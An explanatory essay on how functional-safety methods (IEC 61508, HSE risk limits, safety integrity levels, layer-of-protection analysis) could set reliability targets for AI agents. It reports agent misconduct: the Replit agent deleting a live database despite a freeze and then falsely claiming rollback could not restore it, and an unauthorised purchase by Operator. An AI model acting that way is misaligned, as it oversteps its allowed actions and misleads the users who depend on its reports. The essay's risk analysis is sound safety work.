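# From Measured AI Agent Misbehaviour to Required Reliability in Finance, Industry and Infrastructure

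## What functional safety asks of an AI agent

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with control and protection systems whose failure can hurt people, such as the emergency shutdown in a chemical plant, railway signalling, or the interlock that stops a rotating blade when someone lifts its cover. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published the field's central standard, IEC 61508, in 1998. It requires designers to state how rarely such a system may fail. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks for a user over many steps. When researchers tested agents on everyday work such as email and coding, the agents broke their instructions at rates ranging from under 1% to more than 25% of runs. Whether such agents could be used in a bank, a factory or a power grid depends on how those rates compare with the failure rates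 that functional safety allows there.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's coding agent on a project under a "code and action freeze", meaning that nothing in the live system should change. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, as Fortune (2025) reported from Lemkin's posts. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion. The agent then generated a false statement that the rollback function could not restore the data, which Lemkin recovered by hand. When he pressed for an explanation, the agent generated text about having panicked. That text is poor evidence of what caused the deletion, because it is more output from the same model.

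Similar cases appear in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an online catalogue kept by a group that evaluates advanced models. It lists 44 incidents in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. The group chose the most interesting cases from its own tests and added 24 from public documents and two that companies shared anonymously, so the list shows that such incidents happen but not how often.

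Nobody was harmed in the Replit incident, and the data was recovered. If the same agent had been authorised to move money, its error might have been harder to undo, because a payment to a stranger's account cannot be reliably reversed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) mentions a similar case alongside Replit's, in which OpenAI's Operator agent made an unauthorised purchase without the user's confirmation. If the freeze had covered a plant's pressure settings while a maintenance crew was at work, the error could have injured someone. In each setting the agent would have made the same error, taking an action that its instructions ruled out. The settings differ in whether anything can prevent that action from causing damage.

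Masad's repairs fit this reading. Replit introduced an automatic separation between development and production databases, improved the rollback, and started work on a planning-only mode. The separation keeps a forbidden command away from live data, the rollback limits the loss, and the planning mode stops the model from acting. None of these makes the model less likely to issue such a command. Safety engineers have used such measures for decades and have terms for them.

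### Agents, tools and trajectories

A language model on its own produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a program called a scaffold, which gives the model a description of the task and a list of tools, such as running code, searching the web or issuing a refund. The model writes a request to use a tool, the scaffold executes the request and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write its next request. This repeats until the task ends or something stops it.

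A trajectory is the complete record of one run on one task. It matters more than the final answer because an agent can finish a task correctly after doing something forbidden on the way. Rabanser and colleagues therefore examined full trajectories of agents handling simulated customer-service requests, looking for breaches such as an unauthorised change to a booking. The violation rate is the share of trajectories in which the agent does something its instructions did not allow. A trajectory with one trivial breach counts as much as one that ends in a deleted database, so Rabanser and colleagues score severity separately.

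### A pressure vessel

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005), an introduction to the standard, uses the example of an electric motor. A thermal sensor that cuts the power before the motor overheats is an instance of functional safety, but heat-resistant insulation on the windings is not, even though it may protect against the same hazard.

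*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, works through an example that illustrates most of the remaining terms. A steel vessel separates gas from liquid. A controller holds the pressure steady by adjusting a valve on the outlet. A separate shutdown function, with its own sensor, logic and inlet valve, cuts off the inflow if the pressure rises too high. A purely mechanical relief valve backs up both.

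The gas under pressure is the hazard, a potential source of harm. In IEC 61508, harm means injury to people or damage to their health, to property or to the environment, and risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. If the outlet valve closes when it should not, the pressure rises. This is a demand, an event that requires a protection function to act. Lundteigen assumes one demand a year. The shutdown function and the relief valve are protection layers, safeguards that can each stop the event from causing harm. If the shutdown function fails on one demand in 100 and the relief valve on one in 10, both fail on one in 1,000, and the vessel exceeds its pressure limit about once in 1,000 years. Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the layers are independent, meaning that whatever disables one leaves the other working.

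The inlet valve can fail in two ways. If it closes for no reason, the plant loses production but nobody is in danger. If it seizes open, that is a dangerous failure, meaning one that can lead to harm. It is also silent, because a seized valve looks the same as a working one until it has to move. Operators discover the failure in a test or during a demand.

A requirement for such a function specifies what it must do and how reliably it must do it. In an example from IEC (2022), a valve must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar, and it must do so reliably enough to cut the risk by a factor of 150, which allows roughly one failure in 150 demands. Lemkin's freeze stated what must not happen but gave no figure for how reliably that had to be prevented, and no separate equipment enforced it.

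Financial loss fits these definitions less well, because a misdirected payment doesn't injure anyone. But the IEC allows the standard to be used for systems that mainly guard against failures with serious economic consequences, so the method can be applied to banking once someone defines how large a loss counts as harm.

### Random and systematic failure

Engineers call a failure random when it comes from physical wear or chance, as when a valve corrodes and seizes. Nobody can say which valve will fail next, but records of many similar valves in similar service give a failure rate. A systematic failure comes from a fault in design or specification and recurs whenever its trigger does. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) gives the example of a race condition, in which two threads of a program wrongly access a shared variable at the same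 time. Every copy of the program has this defect, so removing it requires changing the design rather than replacing the copy.

*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) distinguishes a fault, which is an abnormal condition, from a failure, which is the moment when the equipment does not do what it should. A systematic fault can be present in a system for years before the first failure.

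When protection systems used relays and valves, designers worried mainly about wear. With software, their main concern became design. IEC cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery. The primary cause was specification in 44 per cent of them, design and implementation in another 15 per cent, and changes made after the system entered service in 20 per cent. The sample is small, but it suggests that many dangerous faults are introduced before any part has had time to wear out.

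An agent's violations count as systematic failures, because a language model does not wear out, but they can look random. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, with the deliberate randomness in the model's choice of words turned off wherever the provider allowed it, and agents that could solve a task still often failed to do so consistently. Many models also did worse when the researchers rephrased an instruction. An agent's failures therefore seem somewhat random, with a probability that depends on how the request is worded, so a rate measured on one mix of requests may not hold on another. Copies of one model also share the same weaknesses, so a single trigger can make a thousand of them fail on the same day, whereas a thousand valves corrode at different times. Engineers disagree about whether a failure probability is meaningful for this kind of software.

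### Adviser, controller, protection function

A bank might use the same model to draft payments for a clerk to release, to release payments itself, or to monitor outgoing payments and block fraudulent ones. A plant could likewise have it recommend a pressure setting, change the setting, or trip the shutdown. In the first role, the agent advises a human. In the second, it is a controller whose errors create demands on protection. In the third, it is a protection function that must act when a demand comes. As an example, an agent might make 1,000 runs a year beside Lundteigen's vessel, with a violation rate of one per cent.

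As an adviser, the agent produces ten bad proposals a year, and how many get through depends on the operator. If the operator catches nine, one gets through. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a cautious design for an advisory system. The system forecasts how a hydrogen leak will spread while a ship takes on fuel, using small statistical models and no language model. Operators see the forecast and can intervene early. A conventional emergency shutdown trips once the gas reaches a flammable concentration, regardless of the forecast.

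*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) draws the usual conclusion that an assistance system normally needs no safety grade if a human can always override it. That condition is hard to meet when the operator has just approved several hundred sound proposals in a row. The operator also needs time and a source of information other than the agent. IEC's introduction counts decision-support tools among safety-related systems where wrong results affect safety. Still, an agent can be less reliable as an adviser than in any other role. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent which succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

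When the same agent acts as a controller, it has no reader to catch its mistakes. If each of its ten violations closed the outlet valve, the protection layers would face ten demands a year instead of one, and the vessel would exceed its limit about once in 100 years, even though the layers worked as well as before. This estimate is crude, because most violations would do nothing so drastic and engineers use a different measure once demands come more than once a year. It also assumes that the agent cannot reach the protection layers. An agent with credentials for both the outlet valve and the shutdown logic could cause a demand and disable the response in one trajectory.

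As a protection function, the agent would have to close the inlet valve when the pressure rises, and the one per cent violation rate is almost no help in predicting whether it would. That rate counts actions taken against instructions, whereas a protection function usually fails dangerously by not acting. An agent that watched the pressure climb and never touched the valve would have broken no prohibition, so its violation rate, as usually counted, could be zero. The relevant measure is the share of demands on which the agent fails to act, and a test on routine office tasks cannot provide it because it contains no demands.

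Current standards leave little room for AI in this last post. Lundteigen reads the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which is still in force, as not permitting AI. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) reads the same tables less strictly, with AI "not recommended" from the second of the standard's four grades upward, which would leave the lowest grade open. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) describes ways to build AI into a safety function, but it is a technical report, and in October 2026 Flehmig and colleagues described the standard meant to follow it as still under development. The technical report also covers the use of AI to design safety functions. A coding agent that writes shutdown logic holds none of the three posts while the plant runs, but its mistakes would remain as systematic faults in the protection.

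### From a measured rate to a verdict

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that measures such as an agent's unsafe-action rate can serve as evidence in functional-safety analysis "where applicable". Using them this way takes several steps. A regulator or a company first sets the target, which is how often it will tolerate a given harm. Engineers turn the target into a failure budget for each function, which IEC 61508 sorts into four safety integrity levels. Testers then measure how often the agent breaks its instructions. This rate is per trajectory, so someone has to convert it into dangerous failures per demand or per hour in the agent's intended role. They also have to decide how much credit to give the other safeguards, some of which may share a weakness with the agent. They then need to establish how many runs without a dangerous failure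 would support the resulting figure, and whether it still holds after a new model version, a new tool or a different mix of work. A verdict is possible only after all these steps, and it applies to one agent in one role, with the safeguards that surround it there.

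## Setting the tolerable risk

A tolerable risk is the frequency of a given harm that a society, a regulator or a company accepts under stated conditions. Someone has to choose it before testing begins, because a company that picks its target after seeing the results can always pick one that the agent meets. For deaths at work, the usual starting point in Britain is *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), in which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, explains how it decides which risks to permit. HSE developed this framework in a 1988 document comparing the risks of nuclear power with other industrial risks. It still relies on the framework and has not changed its principles.

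HSE described three ways in which regulators had decided what risk is tolerable. Some set a limit that nobody may exceed, because everyone has a right to a certain level of protection. Some weigh the cost of each precaution against the harm it would prevent. Others require the best available technology everywhere. Each method has a drawback when used alone. A fixed limit encourages unrealistic worst-case assumptions, cost-benefit analysis doesn't limit the risk to any one person, and a best-technology rule would require a furniture factory to be as clean as a medicines plant. HSE therefore combined the three. It set a maximum risk, required costs and benefits to be weighed below that maximum, and expected good practice at every level.

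### The risk to one person

HSE regards a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 per year as unacceptable for workers, except in fairly exceptional groups. For members of the public the limit is 1 in 10,000 per year, because someone else imposes the risk on them for the wider benefit of society. HSE treats a risk below 1 in a million per year as broadly acceptable for both groups and does not usually press for further reductions. Between these limits, a risk is tolerable as long as the employer keeps it as low as is reasonably practicable.

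The limit for workers, 1 in 1,000 a year, covers all the work hazards one person faces, so it is not a limit for a single machine or kind of accident. It is also far above the risks workers usually face, and HSE says "these limits rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly chance of a fatal accident was about 1 in 13,000 in farming and forestry, 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 389,000 in services. A builder who aimed only for 1 in 1,000 would have accepted about twenty times the industry's actual risk.

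Companies can set stricter limits of their own. The 61508 Association's *ALARP Framework Version 1* (2019), guidance for the process industries, gives 3 in 100,000 a year as an example of such a limit. The association says "maximum tolerated risk" would be a better name for the limit, since nobody objects to a lower risk. HSE publishes boundaries only for the risk of death, so a bank would have to set its own for financial loss.

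It is a little unclear how binding these numbers are. HSE calls them guidelines for use with common sense and says the framework is not guidance for the companies HSE regulates. In practice, companies treat it as guidance. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) report from their consulting work, in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, that major-hazard sites using their own criteria usually have to show that these are at least as strict as HSE's.

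### As low as reasonably practicable

Even when a risk is within the limit, British law requires employers to reduce it as low as is reasonably practicable, a duty that engineers abbreviate to ALARP. The key case is Edwards v. National Coal Board (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. The court held that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, and may leave the measure out only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

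To illustrate the test, suppose an extra approval step would cut the yearly risk of death for each of 50 workers from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, preventing 0.0045 deaths a year on average. If the company values preventing one death at £2 million, the benefit is £9,000 a year. A step that costs £12,000 a year would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the company would probably still have to take it, because £12,000 is not grossly more than £9,000. The company could refuse if the step cost £900,000 a year, which is 100 times the benefit.

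People can disagree about where "gross" begins between those two sums. HSE has no formula for it, but holds that the acceptable ratio of cost to benefit should rise with the risk. A company cannot use a shortage of money as an excuse. If several options pass the test, it must take the one that leaves the least risk, even when a slightly less protective one is much cheaper.

Most employers never do this arithmetic, because HSE usually accepts established good practice as sufficient. It expects an explicit evaluation where no relevant good practice exists. That probably applies to anyone who wants a language-model agent to control plant equipment, because current standards leave little room for AI. HSE's board noted in January 2026 that existing law obliges employers to manage the risks of the AI they use. HSE is also working with standards bodies on benchmarks for AI in functional safety.

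Under this duty, an operator whose agent already meets the numerical target would still have to remove the agent's credentials for the shutdown system if doing so cost little and lowered the risk further.

### Accidents that kill many people

A limit on individual risk doesn't account for how many people die together. Each victim of an accident that kills a hundred people can have faced the same yearly chance of death as an operator who dies alone. The number of deaths therefore needs a separate criterion, which engineers call societal risk. The individual limit should stay the same however many people are exposed, because a person's own risk doesn't change when others share it. Stanley and colleagues found that companies often get this wrong. Some conclude that if 1 in 100,000 is tolerable for one person, the individual limit for ten people must be 1 in a million.

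For a single major industrial site, HSE proposes that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. The figure comes from studies of the chemical and fuel installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged that the risk was just tolerable after improvements. The criterion therefore reflects a political judgement about one place, and HSE warns that it may not be valid even for burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums. An AI agent working across many sites differs even more from the installations at Canvey Island.

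HSE's later guidance for its own staff, *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, extended the single point to a line on which an accident with ten times as many deaths is permitted a tenth as often. The limit for an accident with 500 deaths would be 1 in 50,000 a year. The guidance has since been withdrawn, but Stanley and colleagues built their proposed targets on this line. The line may be too lenient, because HSE believes that society minds one accident with ten deaths more than ten accidents with one death each.

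### What aviation and nuclear power count

The best-known target in safety engineering is aviation's one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which Rabanser and colleagues cite alongside their own measures of agent reliability. The training company Sassofia (2023) defines a catastrophic failure as one that causes multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The target applies to each kind of catastrophic failure separately. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) gives the target for a whole aircraft as one catastrophic failure per 10 million flight hours. The factor of 100 between the two targets comes from an old and admittedly arbitrary assumption that a large aircraft has about a hundred potential catastrophic failures.

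The target of one failure in a billion hours differs from the limits in HSE's framework largely because it is set per hour and theirs are set per year. A year has 8,760 hours, so an aircraft that just met the target and flew continuously would suffer a given catastrophic failure about once in 114,000 years. The target is strict because of the number of possible victims.

For aircraft, US law, as reproduced on CustomsMobile, requires that a catastrophic failure be extremely improbable and also that it not result from any single failure. By that standard, a designer could not let one agent's mistake bring down an aircraft, however rarely the agent made mistakes.

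Goldman and Tsotsos cite a British target of less than 1 in 10 million a year for a nuclear reactor failure that could kill more than 100 people. This is the stricter of two levels used by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The basic level, which ONR expects new facilities at least to meet, is 1 in 100,000 a year. ONR describes its accident targets as reference levels, not legal limits.

| Target | What it counts | Figure | Per |
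|---|---|---|---|
| British worker | Death of one worker, from all hazards at work | 1 in 1,000 | Year |
| British major-hazard site | An accident that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | Year |
| British nuclear objective | An accident that could kill more than 100 | 1 in 10 million | Year |
| US airliner | One kind of catastrophic failure | 1 in 1 billion | Flight hour |

### One worker, ten hazards, a thousand sites

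Suppose a company runs a plant like the one with Lundteigen's pressure vessel and decides that no worker there should face more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, a target ten times stricter than HSE's ceiling. The most exposed worker faces ten hazards, including overpressure in the vessel. If the company divides the target equally among them, each hazard may contribute at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of death a year.

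Dividing the total tolerable risk among hazards is a convention. The 61508 Association points out that ten events at 1 in 100,000 each and a hundred events at 1 in a million each expose a worker to the same total risk, although every event on the longer list looks broadly acceptable. A company could therefore make any plant look safe by splitting its hazards finely enough. Engineers still need a figure for each hazard, so the association advises them to justify each share against the total. Stanley and colleagues report that dividing by ten is common practice, based on the rough assumption that a site has about ten comparable major hazards. Their own proposal for existing sites is also 1 in 100,000 a year for one hazard, which they get by cutting HSE's ceiling tenfold and taking the midpoint, on a logarithmic scale, between the result and 1 in a million.

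To convert the worker's risk into a frequency for the accident, the company has to know how often the accident would kill the worker. The cautious assumption is that the worker is always present and always dies, so the accident may happen no more than once in 100,000 years. A worker present for a quarter of the time would bear a quarter of the risk. If six operators took equal turns at the vessel, and the accident killed whichever one was there, each would bear a sixth. A limit on individual risk alone would then allow the accident to happen six times as often, with six times as many deaths, which is a good reason to check societal risk as well.

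One plant at this level is very safe. But an AI developer sells the same agent to many plants. If 1,000 sites each run a 1 in 100,000 chance per year, and their accidents are independent, the chance of at least one accident somewhere is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000 ≈ 0.01,

or about 1 in 100 a year. To hold the whole group to 1 in 100,000, each site would have to reach 1 in 100 million.

Copies of one model, however, may not fail independently. In the extreme case, the accident happens at every site on the same day. The chance of an accident somewhere then falls to 1 in 100,000 a year, but the accident kills 1,000 people. The average number of deaths is 0.01 a year in both cases. HSE's criterion of 50 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year also averages 0.01 deaths a year, so if it is extended along the withdrawn line, the thousand identical plants sit exactly on the limit of what is tolerable. The comparison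 is only an analogy, because HSE wrote the criterion for a single site under one company's control. HSE tells employers to assess risk across the whole system rather than location by location, but no plant operator controls the other 999 plants, which leaves a gap in responsibility.

### Matching the human

Many people would skip these calculations and ask only that an agent do the job at least as well as the person it replaces. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes this approach by requiring safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

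One argument for the rule is that an absolute target can exclude an agent that is safer than the human it would replace. Suppose a human operator's slips cause a fatal accident once in 20,000 years, an agent would cause one in 50,000 years, and the company's target is one in 100,000 years. If the company rejects the agent for missing the target, its workers remain exposed to the higher risk. The rule also starts from a risk that people already live with, and HSE likewise uses the present situation as its baseline when judging whether a new measure is worth its cost. However, applying the rule requires a human error rate for the same task, and these rates vary widely with conditions.

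Under HSE's approach, human performance would nevertheless be a minimum. HSE holds that a practice can be universal in an industry and still fall short of ALARP, and The 61508 Association notes that new plants are expected to be safer than old ones. In the example, the company could adopt the agent but would then have to look for affordable ways to close the remaining gap.

Shared errors are a more serious difficulty. Human operators who learn from the same manuals also have errors in common, but they rarely all make the same mistake at the same time. Copies of an agent could cause the same average number of deaths as human operators, but in one disaster instead of many separate accidents. A comparison of averages would not show this difference.

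Speed also matters when comparing an agent with a person, because the result depends on whether errors are counted per decision or per year. If a person makes 1,000 decisions a year and an agent makes 100,000 with the same error rate per decision, the agent makes 100 times as many errors a year. Its errors may also come too quickly for a supervisor to step in.

The company saves the operator's wages, while the people near the plant bear the risk of what the agent does. HSE discusses the case of a factory fan that removes fumes from the workshop but blows them towards the public. The harm outside counts against the benefit inside. An agent that lets a company withdraw its staff from a dangerous area, but makes a release into the neighbourhood more likely, could leave total expected deaths unchanged and still be unfair to the neighbours. The limit on individual risk is also stricter for neighbours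 than for staff.

The comparison still works reasonably well as a floor, provided the company counts harm per year, checks each exposed group separately, and sets another limit for failures that affect many sites at once.

### Numerical thresholds for AI

The worker's limit covers death from any hazard at work, whether a valve, a person or a model caused it, so an agent in a plant does not strictly need its own threshold. Several researchers have still proposed numerical thresholds for AI systems, either for a single component or for the most advanced models as a whole.

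Aviation is furthest along in setting targets for components. Its engineers have traditionally set failure probabilities only for hardware, and have controlled software through the rigour of its development. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, expects regulators to require numerical targets for machine-learnt components as well. His example is a neural network that detects no-entry signs at airports and warns the crew of a taxiing aircraft. Loss of the warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. Pai works through the system's possible causes of failure, allows 2 in 10,000 per flight for signs that the network misses, and from this derives how often it may miss a sign in a single image. The target is lenient because the pilots also look for the signs and remain the main safeguard.

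Goldman and Tsotsos doubt that anyone can show that a vision system meets such a number. Developers do not draw their test images at random from everything the system will encounter, so the measured error rate may be a poor estimate of the real one, and collecting more images in the same way does not help. This objection does not undermine the target itself, because an engineer can know that a component must fail less than twice in 10,000 flights without having a sound way to check that it does.

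Rabanser and colleagues treat an agent's safety as a hard constraint. They argue against including it in an average score, because the average could look good even if the agent causes a catastrophe 1 per cent of the time.

For the most advanced models, the harm considered is often the loss of human control over AI. In May 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark urged companies to calculate the probability of that loss before they release highly advanced systems. He cited as a precedent Arthur Compton's estimate, made before the first nuclear test in 1945, that the chance of a runaway reaction was slightly less than 1 in 3 million. Physicists in 1945 had equations for the reaction they feared, but nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI system might escape control, or an accident record like aviation's. A figure produced today would therefore mostly reflect its assumptions.

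Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung had already raised this difficulty in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). They recommend that companies decide how much risk is too much, use that to set limits on a model's capabilities, and rely mainly on those limits, which are easier to test. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, takes a similar approach. Companies that sign it define their own risk tiers, largely in terms of capabilities, and explain which risks they accept. The code sets no common figure for acceptable risk, so two companies can accept quite different risks and both comply.

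Aviation has a smaller version of this problem. Evacuations vary so much that nobody can determine the probability of the situations in which escape slides and emergency lighting might fail. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) therefore exempts that equipment from the general probability requirement and accepts specific design features or reliability demonstrations instead.

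## Turning the target into a failure budget

To work out how reliable a shutdown valve, or an agent, must be to meet a target of one fatal accident in 100,000 years, an engineer has to know how often the plant needs protecting. A shutdown function that fails on one use in 100 allows one accident a century if the pressure rises too high once a year, but about one every two years if it rises too high every week.

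### Failures per demand and failures per hour

Engineers measure the reliability of safety equipment in two ways, depending on whether it acts on demand or runs continuously. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) contrasts a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system with flight control software. Engineers measure the shutdown system by its average probability of failure on demand (PFD) and the flight software, which runs continuously, by its average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH).

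Under IEC 61508, a function that faces one demand a year or fewer is in low-demand use, and engineers judge it by its PFD. They use PFH for functions in high-demand use, which face more than one demand a year, and for functions that work continuously. Each safety integrity level (SIL) has a PFD band and a PFH band.

| Level | PFD (low demand) | Cuts risk by a factor of | PFH (high demand or continuous) | Years between dangerous failures at that PFH |
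|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 | 11 to 114 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 | 114 to 1,140 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 | 1,140 to 11,400 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 11,400 to 114,000 |

The two scales roughly agree at the dividing line of one demand a year. At that rate, a function with a PFD of 0.1 fails dangerously once in ten years on average. That is about 1.1 × 10^-5 failures per hour, close to the SIL 1 limit on the hourly scale.

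The scale stops at SIL 4 because its limits represent what designers can currently achieve with fairly complex systems, as IEC explains in its 2025 draft of the standard's third edition. The draft keeps both SIL tables. IEC (2026) lists the final vote on the new edition as closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

Few plants need SIL 4. In the first edition of IEC 61511, the process industry's own standard, IEC (2003) told companies to avoid relying on a single SIL 4 function wherever they reasonably could, because such performance is hard to achieve and harder to maintain. It told them to consider changing the process or adding other layers of protection first. A SIL 2 system and a SIL 1 system can together meet a SIL 3 requirement.

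### From demands to deaths

The relation between demands and harm comes from counting. Suppose that the vessel from Lundteigen's example faces one demand a year, that its protection has a PFD of 0.001, and that people are nearby a tenth of the time. In a million years there would be a million demands. The protection would fail on 1,000 of them, and people would be nearby on 100 of those occasions. In general,

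harm frequency = demand frequency × PFD × chance that people are present.

The result is 100 fatal accidents in a million years, or one every 10,000 years, ten times the company's target of one every 100,000 years. The company could make the protection ten times more reliable, cut the demands on it to one every ten years, or keep people further away.

The formula assumes that anyone present dies, and it counts anyone's presence, not just one particular worker's. In a bank, the last factor could be the chance that a wrong payment cannot be recovered.

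As with protection layers, the factors must be independent, but the presence of people often depends on the other factors. If an agent adjusts the valves mainly during the day shift, when maintenance crews are on site, people will be present for far more than a tenth of its errors. An alarm can also draw people towards the danger, for example when site procedures send operators to investigate a suspected leak.

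### Layer of protection analysis

Real plants have several causes of demands and several safeguards. Engineers usually combine them in a layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which applies the same multiplication to each cause and adds up the results. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* gives detailed instructions for LOPA. The Process Safety Leadership Group (PSLG), in which British regulators worked with industry and trade unions, wrote it after the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, where some 300 tonnes of petrol had overflowed from a tank. The method also suits the pressure vessel.

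The team begins by choosing one harmful outcome and its target. For example, the target for a burst vessel that kills someone might be no more than 1 in 100,000 a year. The team then lists every event that could lead to that outcome, including equipment failures, human errors and outside causes such as a change in flow from another site. A review of earlier analyses for HSE found that these lists were incomplete, so companies may have underestimated how often their protection would have to act. PSLG therefore wants the people who do the work to take part, and wants the analysis to describe what they actually do, which may differ from what the designers intended.

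Next, each starting event needs a frequency. For equipment, this is the rate of dangerous failures. For a person, it is the number of times a year the person does the task, multiplied by the chance of a dangerous error each time. The same calculation works for an agent's errors. The number of tasks already reflects how much of the year the agent works, so the team should not reduce the result again for idle hours.

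The team may then reduce the frequency if the event is dangerous only under certain conditions. For instance, a closed outlet valve raises the pressure only while gas is flowing in.

The analyst then credits the protection layers. A layer gets credit only if it can prevent the accident by itself, does not depend on another layer or on whatever started the sequence, and can be checked regularly. Preventing the accident means detecting the danger, deciding what to do and acting in time. An alarm alone therefore gets no credit. The layer must also include an operator who hears the alarm, a valve or pump that still works, and enough time to use it.

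Finally, the team allows for the chance that people are present, adds up the results for all the starting events and compares the total with the target. A new safety function must make up any shortfall. Suppose the vessel's ordinary controller fails dangerously 0.1 times a year and the outlet valve jams 0.05 times a year. Operators also carry out 100 manual operations a year downstream, and one in 1,000 of these blocks the flow, adding another 0.1. The total is 0.25 demands a year. With a relief valve that fails on one demand in ten and people present a tenth of the time, the frequency of fatal accidents would be 0.0025 a year. To meet a target of 1 in 100,000 a year, the plant needs a shutdown function with a PFD of 0.004, which is in the SIL 2 band. The team must still ask whether a further reduction is reasonably practicable.

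In its simplest form, the method rounds every factor to the nearest power of ten and tends to be conservative. A result such as 0.004 is useful for choosing between SIL 1 and SIL 2, but not as a forecast.

### The agent's share

The same calculation can be run backwards to find how many demands an agent may cause. Suppose that an agent replaces the vessel's controller and that the company keeps its target of 1 in 100,000 a year. The shutdown system has a PFD of 0.001, people are present a tenth of the time and, to keep the arithmetic simple, there is no relief valve. The allowed number of demands is

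0.00001 ÷ (0.001 × 0.1) = 0.1 a year,

or one in ten years. If the agent carries out 200 tasks a day, it carries out 73,000 a year. Dividing 0.1 by 73,000 gives about 1.4 hazardous errors per million tasks, or one in 730,000.

A hazardous error here means any action, or failure to act, that makes the pressure rise until the shutdown system has to activate. Many violations of instructions would not do this, and an agent can make a hazardous error while obeying every instruction, for example by misjudging how far to open a valve.

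The budget changes in proportion to each assumption:

| Version of the example | Allowed demands per year | Allowed hazardous errors per million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| People always present | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Shutdown system with PFD of 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Shutdown system with PFD of 0.0001 | 1 | 14 |
| 20 tasks a day | 0.1 | 14 |
| 2,000 tasks a day | 0.1 | 0.14 |

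The number of tasks is probably the least stable of these assumptions. PSLG warns that the number of times a year a site fills a tank can change for commercial reasons without anyone noticing that the safety analysis depended on it. An agent's workload can change much faster. Raising it from 200 tasks a day to 2,000 cuts the permitted error rate per task by a factor of ten, even if the agent and the vessel stay the same.

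The limit of 0.1 demands a year covers every cause, including faults unrelated to the agent, such as a jammed outlet valve. If those faults account for 0.05 demands a year, the agent may cause only the remaining 0.05, which allows about 0.7 hazardous errors per million tasks.

### Limits on ordinary control systems

IEC 61511 limits how much a company can save on the shutdown system by showing that its agent does much better than this. The standard distinguishes safety systems built to its own rules from the "basic process control system" that runs the plant from day to day. Under clause 8.2.2 of the 2003 edition, a company may not assume that a basic process control system has dangerous failures less often than 10^-5 times per hour, which is 0.0876 times a year, or about once in 11 years. Ed Marszal of the safety consultancy Kenexis, who has worked on the American committee for the standard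 since 1994, interprets the 2016 edition as setting the same limit. IEC (2026) still lists that edition as current.

An agent that adjusts the outlet valve would presumably count as part of such a system. At 200 tasks a day, the limit is 1.2 dangerous errors per million tasks. The agent in the example can therefore fit its budget on paper, but it uses 88 per cent of the 0.1 demands allowed each year. If the shutdown system had a PFD of 0.01, the budget would fall to 0.01 demands a year, and no ordinary controller, with or without a language model, could meet it under this rule.

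PSLG applies the limit even where a plant's own records appear to show better performance, unless the company designs and runs the whole control system to IEC 61511. It also applies the limit to the control system as a whole, including any operator who takes part in normal control, so an agent whose proposals a clerk approves would get no better figure than an agent alone. The analysis also cannot assume that a system achieves the limit. If tests show that an agent makes 50 dangerous errors per million tasks, the analysis has to use that rate.

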